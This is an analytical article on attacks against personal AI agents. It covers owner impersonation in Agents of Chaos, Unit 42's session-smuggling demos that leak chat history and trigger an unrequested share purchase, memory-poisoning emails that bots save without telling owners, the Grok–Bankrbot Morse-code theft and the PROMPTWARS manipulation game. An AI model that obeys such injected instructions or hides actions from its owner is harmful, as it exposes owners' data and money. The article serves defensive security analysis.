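Ash did sometimes check who was speaking. When a tester changed his Discord display name to that of Ash's owner, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID was still the tester's and refused his requests. The tester then opened a private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record of the earlier exchange there and accepted him as its owner because of his name and tone. It deleted its memory and settings files at his request, and he was able to give himself administrative access.

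The opposite problem came up when a researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both bots correctly rejected the story. To confirm their decision, they messaged the owner's Discord account to ask whether the person using it was the real owner. This check would have failed if the story had been true, because an impostor who controlled the account would also have said yes.

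The researchers suggest adding the owner's permanent Discord ID to the bot's instructions, which would give it a more reliable identifier to check than a name. This still relies on the model to make the comparison, whereas a contact allowlist in the surrounding software could block a stranger's message before it reaches the model.

OpenClaw's developers objected to the study, according to *The Premise*, an unsigned web page that takes their side. They reportedly said that OpenClaw is meant for a single user, that the researchers created the weaknesses by choosing an insecure configuration, and that the study didn't compare OpenClaw with similar products.

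The objection about the set-up is partly right. An owner who keeps strangers out of the bot's chats would not face the Discord attacks in the same form. But a bot that reads email can receive messages from anyone who knows the address, and the test that overloaded the server used only email. Owners who connect their bots to forums and games also choose to let strangers write to the bots. The study also lacks a comparison, which makes it hard to tell how much of the trouble came from OpenClaw, the two models or the permissions.

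The study also cannot show how often a stranger would succeed. It aimed to show that these failures can happen, which requires only one example, and the researchers did not document every failed attempt. Several testers failed to impersonate an owner before one of them succeeded.

### A forum where every secret is known

*Got a Secret?* does provide rates, and its experiment involves no persuasive stranger. Nobody has to ask a bot for private information; the bots take part in a forum where other bots may be talking about their own owners.

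Priyanshu and colleagues built the forum from 2,533 posts in which real Moltbook bots had introduced themselves, turning each post into the personality of a simulated bot. They invented an owner for each bot, with about 97 facts on subjects such as health, money, legal matters, work and relationships. These facts were in the bot's prompt whenever it was active. Each bot could browse 124 boards, search, vote, post, reply and keep a memory file.

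About a third of the bots used OpenAI's GPT-5, a third GPT-5-mini and a third GPT-5-nano. They wrote 29,945 posts and 81,264 replies over the 25 days of the simulation. Another copy of GPT-5-nano then compared each post or reply with the facts about the owner of the bot that wrote it and marked whether it revealed any of them.

Roughly 2,500 of the 111,209 posts and replies (a little over 2%) leaked something. Leaks most often concerned general identity, such as a name or age, followed by work, schedules and mental health. Less than 2% of the writing on boards about memory and tools leaked something, compared with more than 16% on the board for introductions. In one thread, a neutral opening post drew replies that gave an owner's name, age, employer and health information, and later replies added details about family and personal history that no one had asked for.

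### Are the bots imitating each other?

Replies leaked information 12.8% of the time when the previous reply in the thread had leaked and 1.6% of the time when it had not. This is a factor of eight, although the paper's introduction gives 5.1. Priyanshu and colleagues call this pattern social contagion, meaning that a bot is more likely to disclose information after seeing another bot do so.

The explanation is plausible because a language model generates a likely continuation of its prompt. If four replies in a row each mention an owner's job, a fifth is likely to do the same, even if the prompt began with an instruction to be discreet and no one has argued that disclosure is allowed.

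However, some topics invite personal details from everyone, so the difference between 12.8% and 1.6% doesn't prove that the bots imitated each other. Suppose that 5% of replies are on boards where 16% of replies leak, that the other 95% are on boards where 1% leak, and that no bot is influenced by the others. The overall leak rate would be 1.75%, close to the study's 1.8% for replies. Almost half of all leaks would be on the leaky boards, and so would almost half of the replies that follow a leak. Replies that follow a leak would therefore leak 7.9% of the time, compared with 1.6% for replies that follow a clean one. In this invented example, the rates differ by a factor of almost five without any imitation. Imitation could still explain part of the real difference, but probably less than the factor of eight suggests.

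### Planted posts and an instruction to withhold

A second part of the study could better separate imitation from topic. Priyanshu and colleagues froze the forum after the simulation and placed one bot in it at a time. They left one version of the forum unchanged and made four others with planted posts, in which invented bots casually shared details about their owners. The planted posts appeared on one board, three boards, five boards or all of them, with enough fake upvotes to put them at the top.

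The researchers tested seven models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and preview versions of Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model acted as the bots of ten new owners and could take 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 actions. In half of the runs, the prompt included an instruction not to disclose private information. The researchers also varied whether the bot was already subscribed to boards that matched its owner's interests. The combinations came to 1,000 runs per model.

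Across the OpenAI models, the leak rate was 45.3%. Priyanshu and colleagues contrast this with 19.95% on CIMemories, an earlier test of whether models reveal stored personal details in single tasks where those details don't belong. They conclude that a social setting makes leaks more likely. This is plausible, but the tests also differ in other ways. A bot on the forum could take up to 50 actions, and most models leaked more in longer runs. At 50 actions, several had leak rates of around 50% to 60%, while others were between 20% and 30%.

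The instruction to withhold private information helped, but how much depended on the model. The paper gives these totals for three of them:

| Model | Leaking posts and replies without the instruction | With the instruction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,296 | 482 | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2,889 | 2,194 | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 2,624 | 2,102 | 20% |

Each total covers 500 runs, so even GPT-5 with the instruction averaged almost one leaking post or reply per run. The totals don't account for how much each model wrote, so a model that posted less would also seem more discreet. According to the project page for *Got a Secret?*, the leak rate with the instruction remained above 37.8% for most models. The paper's abstract gives the same figure without "most", which makes the instruction seem less useful than it was for GPT-5.

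It's less clear what effect the planted posts had. In one extreme case, a bot that had read such posts disclosed private facts in 27 of the 29 things it wrote. But the paper's text doesn't give a separate leak rate for each of the five versions of the forum. The 45.3% also can't be compared directly with the 2% from the simulation, because the frozen forum used different owners and a different procedure. Comparing the unchanged forum with the one that had planted posts on every board would best test imitation.

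Some models often reveal a secret even when a game depends on keeping it. *SocialGym* (2026) tested models on Chameleon, a game in which all players but one know a secret word and try to hide it from the one who doesn't. In games where nobody had given the word as a clue, players using GPT-5-mini still said it during the discussion 68% of the time, and players using GPT-4o did so 96% of the time. Someone had to say the word first in each game where it leaked, so imitation can't explain all of the leaks.

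### How far the simulation resembles a real bot

*Got a Secret?* used GPT-5-nano to judge what counted as a leak. Priyanshu and colleagues advise treating their figures as an upper bound, partly because the judge can only approximate whether a disclosure was inappropriate. Many owners, for example, wouldn't mind if a bot mentioned their first name on a board for introductions. But the count may miss hints and partial disclosures, because the judge was supposed to count a fact only if the bot stated it in full.

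The owners were invented, and their bots always had nearly a hundred private facts in context. A real bot may have fewer sensitive facts or need to look them up. The difference may be smaller than it seems, though, because OpenClaw also adds a file about the owner to the prompt on every turn, and after months of work a bot's notes may contain a lot about its owner.

In another respect, the frozen forum was easier on the bots than a real one would be, because the planted posts never changed and nobody replied to what the bot wrote. If a bot mentioned its owner's employer on a live forum, another bot could ask what the owner does there.

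## Unit 42's tests of a hostile bot in a long conversation

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a third-party bot that manipulated another bot while doing a job for it. This test differed from two later studies. In *Agents of Chaos*, people tried to manipulate the bots, and in *Got a Secret?*, the bots had no hostile aims.

### How one bot hands work to another

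The two bots communicated through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that lets AI agents from different developers find each other, delegate tasks and return results. Suppose a personal bot is planning a trip and asks a travel company's bot to find a train. The travel bot may need to ask whether the owner prefers to leave in the morning. A2A lets both bots keep a history of the session, so the travel bot can continue the same task once it has the answer.

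Unit 42 compares A2A with the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting language models to tools and data. Servers using this protocol usually treat each request separately and don't run an AI model, so they have little opportunity to adapt to what a bot has already told them.

Before delegating a task, a bot can read the other bot's agent card, which describes what that bot does and lists its skills, with examples of how to use them. The card is untrusted content, and Unit 42 lists several ways to abuse it. The description could contain a prompt injection, or the examples could lead a bot to include credentials or private details in its request. A card could also imitate the name of a well-known bot, and an operator could change a harmless card after other bots have started to rely on it. Unit 42 recommends signing the cards cryptographically. Signatures would expose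 an impostor but wouldn't help if the bot's real operator were hostile.

### Extra questions before the answer

Unit 42 calls its attack "agent session smuggling". It starts with an ordinary request from the victim's bot. While the task is open, the hostile bot sends back questions or instructions, and the victim's bot handles them as part of the job. The hostile bot then delivers the requested answer. The victim normally sees only that answer, which may be perfectly good.

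According to Unit 42, the attack exploits a bot's tendency to trust the bots it works with, so any system in which bots remember a conversation could be vulnerable. The attack doesn't require a flaw in A2A. The risk is lower if one administrator controls all the bots, but the owner of a personal bot doesn't control third-party bots.

### The disclosed chat history and the unrequested trade

In both demonstrations, the victim was a financial assistant that could look up a user's portfolio and profile and buy or sell stocks. Unit 42's *AIエージェントが暴走するとき* (2025), the Japanese edition of the article, says the assistant ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The hostile bot was a research assistant whose official job was to find and summarize company news. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from the same family, and its only tool was Google Search. Unit 42 built both bots by adapting examples from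 Google's Agent Development Kit.

In the first demonstration, the user asked the financial assistant for the portfolio and profile, then for a briefing on AI market news. The assistant passed the news request to the research bot, which replied with a series of harmless-looking questions, supposedly to clarify the task. The assistant's answers gradually revealed its standing instructions, its tools and the exact format for using them, and its whole chat history with the user. The assistant's log has 17 entries between the original request and the final news briefing, all from this additional exchange.

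In the other demonstration, the user again asked for news, and the research bot told the assistant that processing the request required further steps. The assistant followed these instructions and bought 10 shares the user hadn't asked for. The log shows four additional actions between the request and the answer. The user received the news summary as expected.

Unit 42 could see each internal step because it used a developer interface that displays them. It expects an ordinary chat app to show only the final answer, but it didn't test this with real users. If the assistant bought shares, the user might later notice them in their portfolio, but a leaked chat history would leave nothing similar for the user to notice.

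The demonstrations show that the attack can work, but not how often. Unit 42 gives no success rate, and it designed both bots and let the assistant trade without the user's approval. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also an older model now. Palo Alto Networks sells security products for AI systems, and the article recommends several of them, so the company has an interest in making the threat seem serious. Unit 42 does say that it hasn't seen the attack in the wild. A real theft through two bots, in which a reply by Grok became a payment order to Bankrbot, worked differently.

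### Why several turns help the attacker

Together, the two demonstrations show how a conversation helps an attacker. To trigger the purchase, the attacker had to know which tools the assistant had. Unit 42 assumed that this information was public or came from the earlier attack. A hostile bot can find this out by asking, whereas an attacker who plants a sentence has to guess.

Having several turns also lets the hostile bot start with questions that fit the task. A research bot preparing a news briefing could reasonably ask which companies the user has invested in. It could then ask how the assistant gets this information, and then what else the assistant can do. The assistant might have refused if the bot had started by asking for a list of its tools.

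Unit 42 recommends that the victim's bot compare each message with the original task and end the session if the conversation drifts too far. This would probably catch an instruction to buy shares during a request for news. It seems less likely to catch a question about the user's investments, which is close to the subject of the briefing. Unit 42 reports no test of this defense. It considers confirmation outside the chat to be the most effective protection for sensitive actions.

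The evidence that longer attacks work better is mostly indirect. Unit 42 cites a study by Nathaniel Li and colleagues, who found that defenses against harmful requests often failed when people made the requests over several turns. The attackers in that study were people trying to get forbidden answers from a model, not bots trying to misuse another bot's tools. Unit 42 did not try to get the same secrets or the same trade with a single message, which would have been a more direct comparison.

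### An email that leaves a false memory

A hostile instruction can also outlast the conversation if the bot saves it to memory. Two studies from 2026 measured how often this happens. Both used emails rather than conversations between bots, so the attacker could send only one message and got no reply to learn from.

In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to plant false facts and preferences in bots' memory. For example, an email might lead a bot to note that its owner has changed pharmacies, and the bot might then send the next prescription to the wrong place. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the bot saved the false statement, didn't mention saving it in its reply to the owner, and later acted on it in a new session.

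Unit 42's researchers wrote 200 possible cases about subjects such as health, money and computer security. They put the false statement from each case directly into the memory of an OpenClaw bot that used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and kept the 108 cases in which the bot behaved as the researchers intended. Because they removed the cases that didn't work, the success rates don't show how often a random false memory would do harm.

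The researchers made up for the lack of replies by rehearsing the attack on a simulated bot. They trained a small language model, MemGhost, to write emails that made the simulated bot save a statement without mentioning it. They used 52 cases for training and tested MemGhost on the other 56, with one email per case. The test inboxes also contained harmless emails.

The table gives the share of attacks that met all three conditions. The bot read the email during a scheduled check, after the owner asked it to check the inbox, or after the owner asked it to check the inbox and report what it had checked and done. The Claude models ran in a bot built with Anthropic's software, and the others ran in OpenClaw.

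| Model | Scheduled check | Owner asks for a check | Owner also asks what the bot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% | 19.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91.1% | 76.8% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 75.0% | 42.9% | Not tested |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.6% | 21.4% | Not tested |

The attack worked better during scheduled checks, when a bot often reports nothing to its owner. MiniMax-M2.5 saved the false statement in 98.2% of cases, but it did well in the second column because its replies often included its internal reasoning, which revealed the attack.

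Crude attacks did much worse. The researchers tested emails that openly told the bot to save a statement and not mention it, some with common prompt injection tricks. None succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Asking the bot what it did was an easy and surprisingly effective defense. With GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw, it cut the attack's success rate from 75.0% to 1.8%. However, the bot still saved the false statement in 67.9% of cases, so the owner would have to read the report, recognize the problem and delete the entry. Asking also doesn't help with scheduled checks unless the owner makes them produce a similar report and reads it.

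Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tested three technical defenses. DataSentinel, which inspects incoming text for injections, missed 91.59% of the emails. AgentDoG, which reviews everything a bot did during a task, missed 93.46% of the attacks on OpenClaw but only 40.38% of those on the bot built with Anthropic's software. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside text, still saved the false statement in 49.07% of cases. That percentage corresponds to 53 out of 108, so this test may have included the cases MemGhost was trained on, which would make the defense look worse than it is.

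The study starts with the email already in the inbox, though a spam filter might stop some of these emails earlier. Language models also did the scoring. The researchers expect the attack to work through other kinds of outside text, but they didn't test forum posts or messages from other bots. In the closest case in *Agents of Chaos*, Ash saved a link to a document that a stranger could keep editing.

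### A planted instruction that waits

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) studied an instruction that stays dormant in a bot's memory until the owner mentions something private. In the test, a simulated email assistant reads a hostile email once and saves the instruction. Many sessions later, the owner asks for help with a tax return and mentions an income. The assistant then emails the owner's message to the attacker. The researchers counted the attack as a success only if all the personal details in the message reached the attacker.

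The researchers used software to generate many versions of each email, test them on a copy of the assistant and improve the best ones over up to 40 rounds. The attacker knew the assistant's standing instructions and how its memory worked, more than MemGhost's attacker knew. The results therefore better reflect what a well-informed attacker could achieve than what an average criminal would.

After 100 harmless sessions, the attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of tests with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the type of memory. For GPT-5-mini, the range was 15% to 85%. Waiting longer did not clearly weaken the attack. For two types of memory, the results varied a lot with the order of the harmless sessions, so small differences between the percentages probably don't mean much.

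Das and colleagues then tested four restrictions on memory or on sending email. The table shows the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attack rates cover the types of memory each defense applied to. The last column gives the average success rate on harmless tasks for a bot that searches its past conversations for relevant passages.

| Defense | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
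| None | 80–100% | 99% |
| Save only what the owner writes | 5–10% | 89% |
| Save nothing more in a session after reading email | 0–5% | 71% |
| Limit each memory to 80 characters | 20–85% | 89% |
| Block sending after the bot reads email or a memory that may come from it | 0% | 71% |

Some defenses make particular tasks nearly impossible, which the averages don't show. A bot that saves only the owner's words has trouble remembering its own suggestions, such as a travel plan it proposed last week. If it saves nothing after reading email, it can't learn a new contact's address from a message. The character limit is less disruptive, but an attacker can write a shorter instruction.

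The rule that blocks sending is the only one with a mathematical proof. The software around the bot marks a session as untrusted when the bot reads an email, and everything the bot saves after that carries the same mark. If a later session retrieves one of these memories, that session becomes untrusted too, and the software blocks all outgoing email. The bot therefore can't send email once it has retrieved the planted instruction. The proof assumes that no mark is ever lost, as would happen if the bot copied text from an untrusted source into a memory that the software treats as safe.

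The rule stops the bot from reading and answering an email on its own, which is a large part of what people want from an email assistant. It also offers little protection against the false memories that MemGhost plants. A bot that has saved the wrong medical fact can give its owner bad advice without sending anything. Preventing the bot from saving outside text would address both attacks, but it would also keep the bot from remembering useful things that other people tell it.

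## How a reply by Grok became a payment order to Bankrbot

On May 4, 2026, someone on X took about 3 billion cryptocurrency tokens from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot, apparently by asking Grok to translate a message. Most reports valued the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. This was a real theft, unlike the attacks by Unit 42 and MemGhost, which took place in tests.

Grok replies publicly on X when a user tags it. Bankrbot, which belongs to the company Bankr, trades cryptocurrency. A user tags Bankrbot in a post and writes in ordinary language what to buy, sell or send, and it makes the transaction on a blockchain, a public record of who holds which tokens.

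### The wallet and an earlier loss

Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with Bankrbot, and Grok's account got one in March 2025. On March 7, a user asked Grok to name a new token. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and the user had Bankrbot launch it, as Peaster describes in *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (2025). Grok counted as the token's creator, so its wallet received trading fees. Within three days, all DRB tokens together were worth $38 million. The boom soon faded, but by March 14 the wallet had collected more than $600,000.

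Later on the day of the launch, a user manipulated Grok into handing over about 4 ETH (the main currency of the Ethereum network) from the fees it had just earned. Bankr's co-founder, known only as Deployer, announced that Bankrbot would stop responding to Grok. Deployer said the chatbot "was not built to responsibly manage its own wallet and safeguard its funds", according to CoinGlass' *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X*. OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025) nevertheless classified the token launches as background information rather than an incident, because the OECD saw no evidence of harm.

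It's unclear who was responsible for the money. After the 2026 theft, Bankr said that whoever controls Grok's X account controls the wallet, and that Bankr doesn't hold the keys. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Deployer added that nobody at xAI administered the wallet. Cryptoast's *Plus de 200 000 dollars volés à une IA* quotes Vadim, a specialist in AI agents, who agrees that xAI had no keys but says that Bankr had operational control and simply executed whatever appeared in Grok's feed.

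Both descriptions may be accurate. Peaster reports that the wallet used technology from Privy, which supplies wallets for other companies' apps. Bankr may therefore not have held the keys, even though its bot could trigger a payment.

### From a membership token to a transfer

The attacker apparently began by sending Grok's wallet a Bankr Club Membership NFT, a unique blockchain token that works as a membership card for Bankr's users. Anyone who knows a wallet's address can send it an NFT without the recipient's approval.

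John reports in *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* that the wallet had only a limited ability to send money until the membership unlocked the rest. This fits a copy of Bankr's documentation published by HivemindOS, which says that users need a Club subscription or paid credits to start making transactions. But the copy may not reflect the rules on the day of the theft.

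It's less certain that the attacker supplied the membership NFT. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* says the attacker found it in the wallet before the theft, while most other reports describe it as a gift. The blockchain should show who sent it and when, but the reports don't cite that transaction.

The attacker then posted a message in Morse code and asked Grok to translate it. This step has the weakest evidence, because the attacker deleted the post and, soon afterwards, the account. CryptoSlate couldn't see the original post and reconstructed the sequence from other posts on X. John writes that nobody recovered the text and mentions Morse code only as one of several tricks known from similar attacks.

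MEXC's *X user tricks Grok and Bankrbot into sending $200K using Morse code* (2026) reprints an approximate translation that Grok gave later, in which the message told Bankrbot to send 3 billion DRB to "my wallet". That wording probably isn't exact, because in a reply by Grok, "my wallet" would mean Grok's own wallet, and the tokens would not have moved. Cryptoast's version makes more sense because it includes the beginning of the recipient's address. Grok may also have pieced its translation together from other people's posts about the theft.

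Grok published the translation as a reply that included Bankrbot's tag, according to CryptoSlate. Bankr's statement that a prompt injection "got grok to issue a transfer instruction to Bankr" broadly supports this, but the part BeInCrypto quotes doesn't mention Morse code or the NFT.

The transfer is certain because it is recorded on the blockchain. John gives the transaction's identifier and its place in block 45543997 of Base, a network built on top of Ethereum. Three billion DRB left Grok's wallet for an address that begins with 0xe8e47. Bankrbot also announced the payment on X. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* uses "reportedly" for almost every step, including the transfer, where the caution isn't really necessary.

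John, relying on an X user called Jeremybtc, reports that the recipient then moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them almost immediately. BeInCrypto describes the same sequence in similar terms, so it may have used the same source.

### What the tokens were worth and how much came back

The blockchain records how many tokens moved but not their dollar value. MEXC reports that people trade very little DRB, so a large sale can change the price a lot. Estimates therefore depend on which price the reporter used. The lowest estimate, $150,000, appears in several accounts, including Rivera Campos's *How Grok got prompt-injected* (2026). OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* gives the most commonly repeated range.

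| Report | Value of the tokens | What the attacker returned |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera Campos | $150,000–174,000 | About 80% |
| BeInCrypto | About $150,000 in one place, nearly $174,000 in another | About 80% |
| OECD | $150,000–200,000 | No figure |
| CryptoSlate | $155,000–200,000 | 80%, according to Deployer |
| John | $174,000 | Most of it |
| MEXC | About $200,000 | Everything, in ETH and USDC |
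| Cryptoast | About $210,000 | No figure |

The attacker may have received less than any of these amounts, because selling so many tokens pushed the price down.

Bankr's statement that 80% of the money was returned is more credible than MEXC's claim that all of it was. Bankr gave the lower figure even though it had an interest in making the recovery look complete. MEXC published its article on the day of the theft and may have mistaken a partial return for a full one.

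Deployer said Bankr would discuss the remaining 20% with the DRB community. Sources also disagree about why the attacker returned the rest. CryptoSlate mentions reports that the attacker kept some of the tokens as an informal bug bounty, the kind of reward companies pay people who tell them about security faults. A group called the DRB Task Force describes it as outright theft and says the attacker offered to return 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details. If that's true, the attacker returned most of the money because he had hidden his identity badly, and a more careful thief could have kept it all.

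### The right account but the wrong person

Bankrbot treated a post from an X account as an order from the owner of that account's wallet. This works reasonably well for a person's account, because the person who writes the post normally wants to make the payment. But Grok replies to strangers, whose requests influence what it posts. A stranger who asks for a translation can decide almost every word of the reply. So even if Bankrbot correctly identified Grok as the author, it could not tell whether anyone entitled to the money had approved the payment.

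The order became dangerous only when Grok repeated it. If the attacker had sent it directly to Bankrbot, the bot would have looked for the 3 billion tokens in the attacker's own wallet.

The attacker therefore did not need to break into either bot, steal Grok's password or obtain the wallet's private key. Grok did what the user asked, and Bankrbot carried out a properly worded order from an account with the necessary permissions. Computer security has long used the term "confused deputy" for a program tricked into using its authority for someone who has none. Grok fits the description, although xAI built it to answer questions, not to look after money. The attack also differs from session smuggling, where one of the two bots was hostile from the start.

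The Morse code may have mattered less than the headlines suggest. Rivera Campos argues that it made the message look harmless to Grok's safety filters. This is plausible, but without the original post we can't tell whether plain English would have worked too. Peaster mentions no encoding in the March 2025 loss. Encoding the message did help in another way, because a request to translate gives a chatbot a good reason to repeat someone else's words exactly.

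Rivera Campos recommends treating any translated or decoded text as suspect before passing it to a system that can act on it. Giskard, the company that published her article, sells tests for such weaknesses. xAI would have difficulty applying this advice to everything Grok posts, because it would have to recognize the commands of every bot that reads X. Bankr only had to check the orders that reached Bankrbot. Vadim similarly argues in Cryptoast that the solution is to stop building systems that accept a language model's text as permission to move money, rather than to make the models smarter. CryptoSlate recommends that separate software check the recipient, the amount and the user's confirmation before the wallet signs.

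The same fault could affect a personal bot that has no wallet. Suppose a café owner's bot answers customers' emails, and her coffee supplier accepts orders sent from the bot's address. A customer asks the bot to translate a short message into Italian and to send the translation to the supplier too. The message is an order for forty kilos of beans for delivery to the customer's home, and the supplier charges the café. The owner could have checked every tool the bot had and found none for payments, because the danger came from the supplier treating the bot's emails as orders.

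### The block that Bankr lost

After the loss in March 2025, Bankr added a fixed rule to its software to ignore Grok's replies, so that one language model couldn't pass malicious instructions to another. Deployer said that Bankr later rewrote its agent and failed to carry the rule over.

The loss of a rule that makes Bankrbot ignore orders from Grok could easily go unnoticed, because the rule has no visible effect on ordinary users and they don't complain when it's missing. To find out whether the rule still works, someone has to have Grok send a harmless order and see whether Bankrbot ignores it. Neither Bankr's explanation nor the press reports mention such a test.

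Bankr has since added a stricter block on Grok's account, but any other chatbot that repeats strangers' words on X and has a Bankr wallet could have the same weakness, unless Bankr also blocks that chatbot or changes its own way of authorizing payments.

Bankr also pointed wallet owners to several optional controls. Owners can limit what an API key (a credential that lets a program send orders to Bankr) may do and which internet addresses may use it. These limits wouldn't have stopped the theft, because the order came through X. Another setting, which keeps Bankrbot from acting on replies on X, would have prevented the theft. But an owner has to turn it on, and nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet.

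Default limits are more useful for a neglected wallet. By August 2026, Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* listed a default spending limit of $500 a day. At that rate, removing $150,000 would have taken at least 300 days.

xAI doesn't appear to have commented on the theft. John quotes a post in which Grok wrote that "AI agents and onchain tools still need tighter safeguards". But Grok's posts are the output of a chatbot, so this tells us little about what xAI thinks or plans to change.

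### Fourteen more wallets

Bankr had another security failure about two weeks later. It first stopped transactions as a precaution after reports of compromised wallets, according to BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached*. In a May 19, 2026 post, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets. It suspended all transfers, trades and token launches while it investigated, and promised to reimburse all losses.

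The two incidents were so close together that people suspected a connection. MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* reports that a commentator called Xian thought prompt injection was part of the method. But in its announcement, Bankr didn't explain how the attacker had gained access, mention Grok, or link the attacker to the person who had taken the DRB tokens.

Bankr told the affected users to stop using their wallets entirely. This would make sense if the attacker had obtained keys or logins, in which case they might not have needed to fool a language model. But it would also be a reasonable precaution while the company was still working out what had happened. A shared cause is possible but unproven.

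### A bot that published its own keys

In February 2026, a bot called Owockibot published the keys to its own wallet, which led to a loss of about $2,100. Nobody has shown that an attacker manipulated the bot into doing this.

The amount was much smaller than in the Grok theft, but a published key is harder to contain than a bad payment order. Grok's order had to go through Bankrbot, which could have rejected it. Someone who has a wallet's private key can sign a payment without involving the bot, so restrictions in the bot's software no longer help. Deleting the post doesn't help either if someone has already copied the key. The owner has to move the remaining funds to a new wallet before anyone else takes them.

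## PROMPTWARS, a game in which bots try to manipulate each other

PROMPTWARS is a word game on the website AgentArcade. Its skill, *Agent Arcade* by the ClawHub user shawnlewis, calls it a game of "social engineering and persuasion". Two bots each get a secret target word and take turns sending messages of up to 500 characters. A bot wins if it gets its opponent to say the bot's own target word, and loses if it says either word itself. For example, a bot whose word is "umbrella" might mention a rainy holiday and ask what its opponent would pack. If neither bot has won after 20 turns, the match is a draw.

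The rules resemble those of Adversarial Taboo, a research game described in *Adversarial Language Games for Advanced Natural Language Intelligence* (2019). In that game, only one player has a target word, and the other can win by guessing it. In PROMPTWARS, both players are attackers and no rule rewards a correct guess, so a bot can't win through caution alone.

### How much an opponent can write

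The skill doesn't define a turn. If every message counts as one, a drawn match has 20 messages. The opponent sends 10 of them, with at most 5,000 characters in total, or roughly 800 English words. In Adversarial Taboo, a turn consists of one message from each player (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024, *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*). Counted that way, the opponent sends 20 messages with at most 10,000 characters in total, or roughly 1,700 words.

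A prompt injection can fit in one sentence, so the number of attempts probably matters more than the total length. The opponent has 10 or 20 attempts and can adapt each one to the bot's last reply. The limits on attempts and length apply only to a single match, so a bot that plays ten matches a day could read 50,000 to 100,000 characters from as many as ten strangers.

### Why the bot has to answer

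A bot has to reply to its opponent in PROMPTWARS, whereas on Moltbook its owner can tell it to read posts without replying. A bot that sent the same stock reply every turn would probably get a draw, unless that reply contained the opponent's word. To win, it has to steer the conversation, which requires reading and responding to what the opponent writes. The skill's advice is to be conversational and watch for traps, which leaves the defense to the model's judgment.

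Pretending to be the game's server could even be a good move. An opponent might write that the match has ended and ask which word the bot had. A bot that believes this and answers loses, because it has said its own word. The PROMPTWARS rules in the skill don't forbid such tricks, since they restrict only the length of messages. Adversarial Taboo has a judge that checks whether each sentence is grammatical and relevant to the conversation, which would rule out some of these tricks.

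### What the owner can lose

A bot that loses a match loses some standing on a leaderboard. But the model that reads the opponent's messages may also have access to the owner's files, notes and credentials, and the game does not separate these from the target word.

Private details can come out even if both bots are only trying to win. Suppose the opponent has to get a personal bot to say "dentist". An easy way is to ask what's on its owner's calendar this week. If the bot replies that its owner is seeing the dentist on Thursday at three, it loses the match and also tells a stranger when the owner will be out. If there is no dentist appointment, the opponent may still learn about the rest of the owner's week.

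An opponent with aims beyond winning could ask for a password or a home address, which would each fit easily in 500 characters. If the bot can run commands or save memories, the opponent could also try to make it act between turns. Tests in *Agents of Chaos* and by Unit 42 show that such requests sometimes work. ClawHub's page for the skill reports no such case in PROMPTWARS. The page lists about 2,700 downloads but only seven installations, so perhaps few bots have played, although an owner could also give a bot the instructions without installing the skill through ClawHub.

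### Keys, a public post and a heartbeat

To register, a bot needs a verified Moltbook account and a file on its computer with the account's key. The bot sends AgentArcade its Moltbook name and gets a code back. It then uses the Moltbook key to post the code on any board, which proves that it controls the account. AgentArcade issues its own key, which the bot saves in a second file.

This procedure sensibly has the bot send its Moltbook key only to Moltbook, since AgentArcade needs just the bot's name and the public post. But anyone on the forum can see from the post that the bot plays against strangers. An opponent who knows the bot's name could search its older posts for details about the owner before the match. The two key files are also a risk if the bot can open files during play, because an opponent may persuade it to reveal a key.

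The skill also recommends adding a line to the bot's heartbeat checklist so that the bot reads and follows a file in the skill's folder. Unlike Moltbook's heartbeat file, this one is on the owner's machine, so its instructions normally change only when the skill is updated. But if the file sends the bot to a web page for instructions, those can change without an update.

### What ClawHub's review flagged

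ClawHub put a warning on the skill. VirusTotal rated it suspicious, as did OpenClaw's own review, with medium confidence. The review's main complaint was that the skill's listing declares no credentials, but its instructions require a Moltbook key and store another key. The review also flagged the public post and the possibility that the heartbeat might lead to continued automatic activity.

The review found no proof of malice. The skill contains no code and requests no special privileges, and the reviewer concluded that it "appears to be a legitimate game". The review recommends using a separate Moltbook account, letting the bot play only when the owner asks, and leaving out the heartbeat.

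The review doesn't cover the opponent's messages, which are probably the bigger danger. Even if shawnlewis fixed the main complaint by declaring both keys in the listing, the opponent could still send any message. ClawScan couldn't have checked these messages, because they don't exist until a match starts.

Other users have republished the skill with the same rules and requirements. One copy, *agentarcade*, names FrankTheFixer as its author. ClawHub also flagged another copy, *Agentarcade*, as suspicious. Because several listings are nearly identical, an owner could easily install one that someone has altered.

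### Experiments with manipulative opponents

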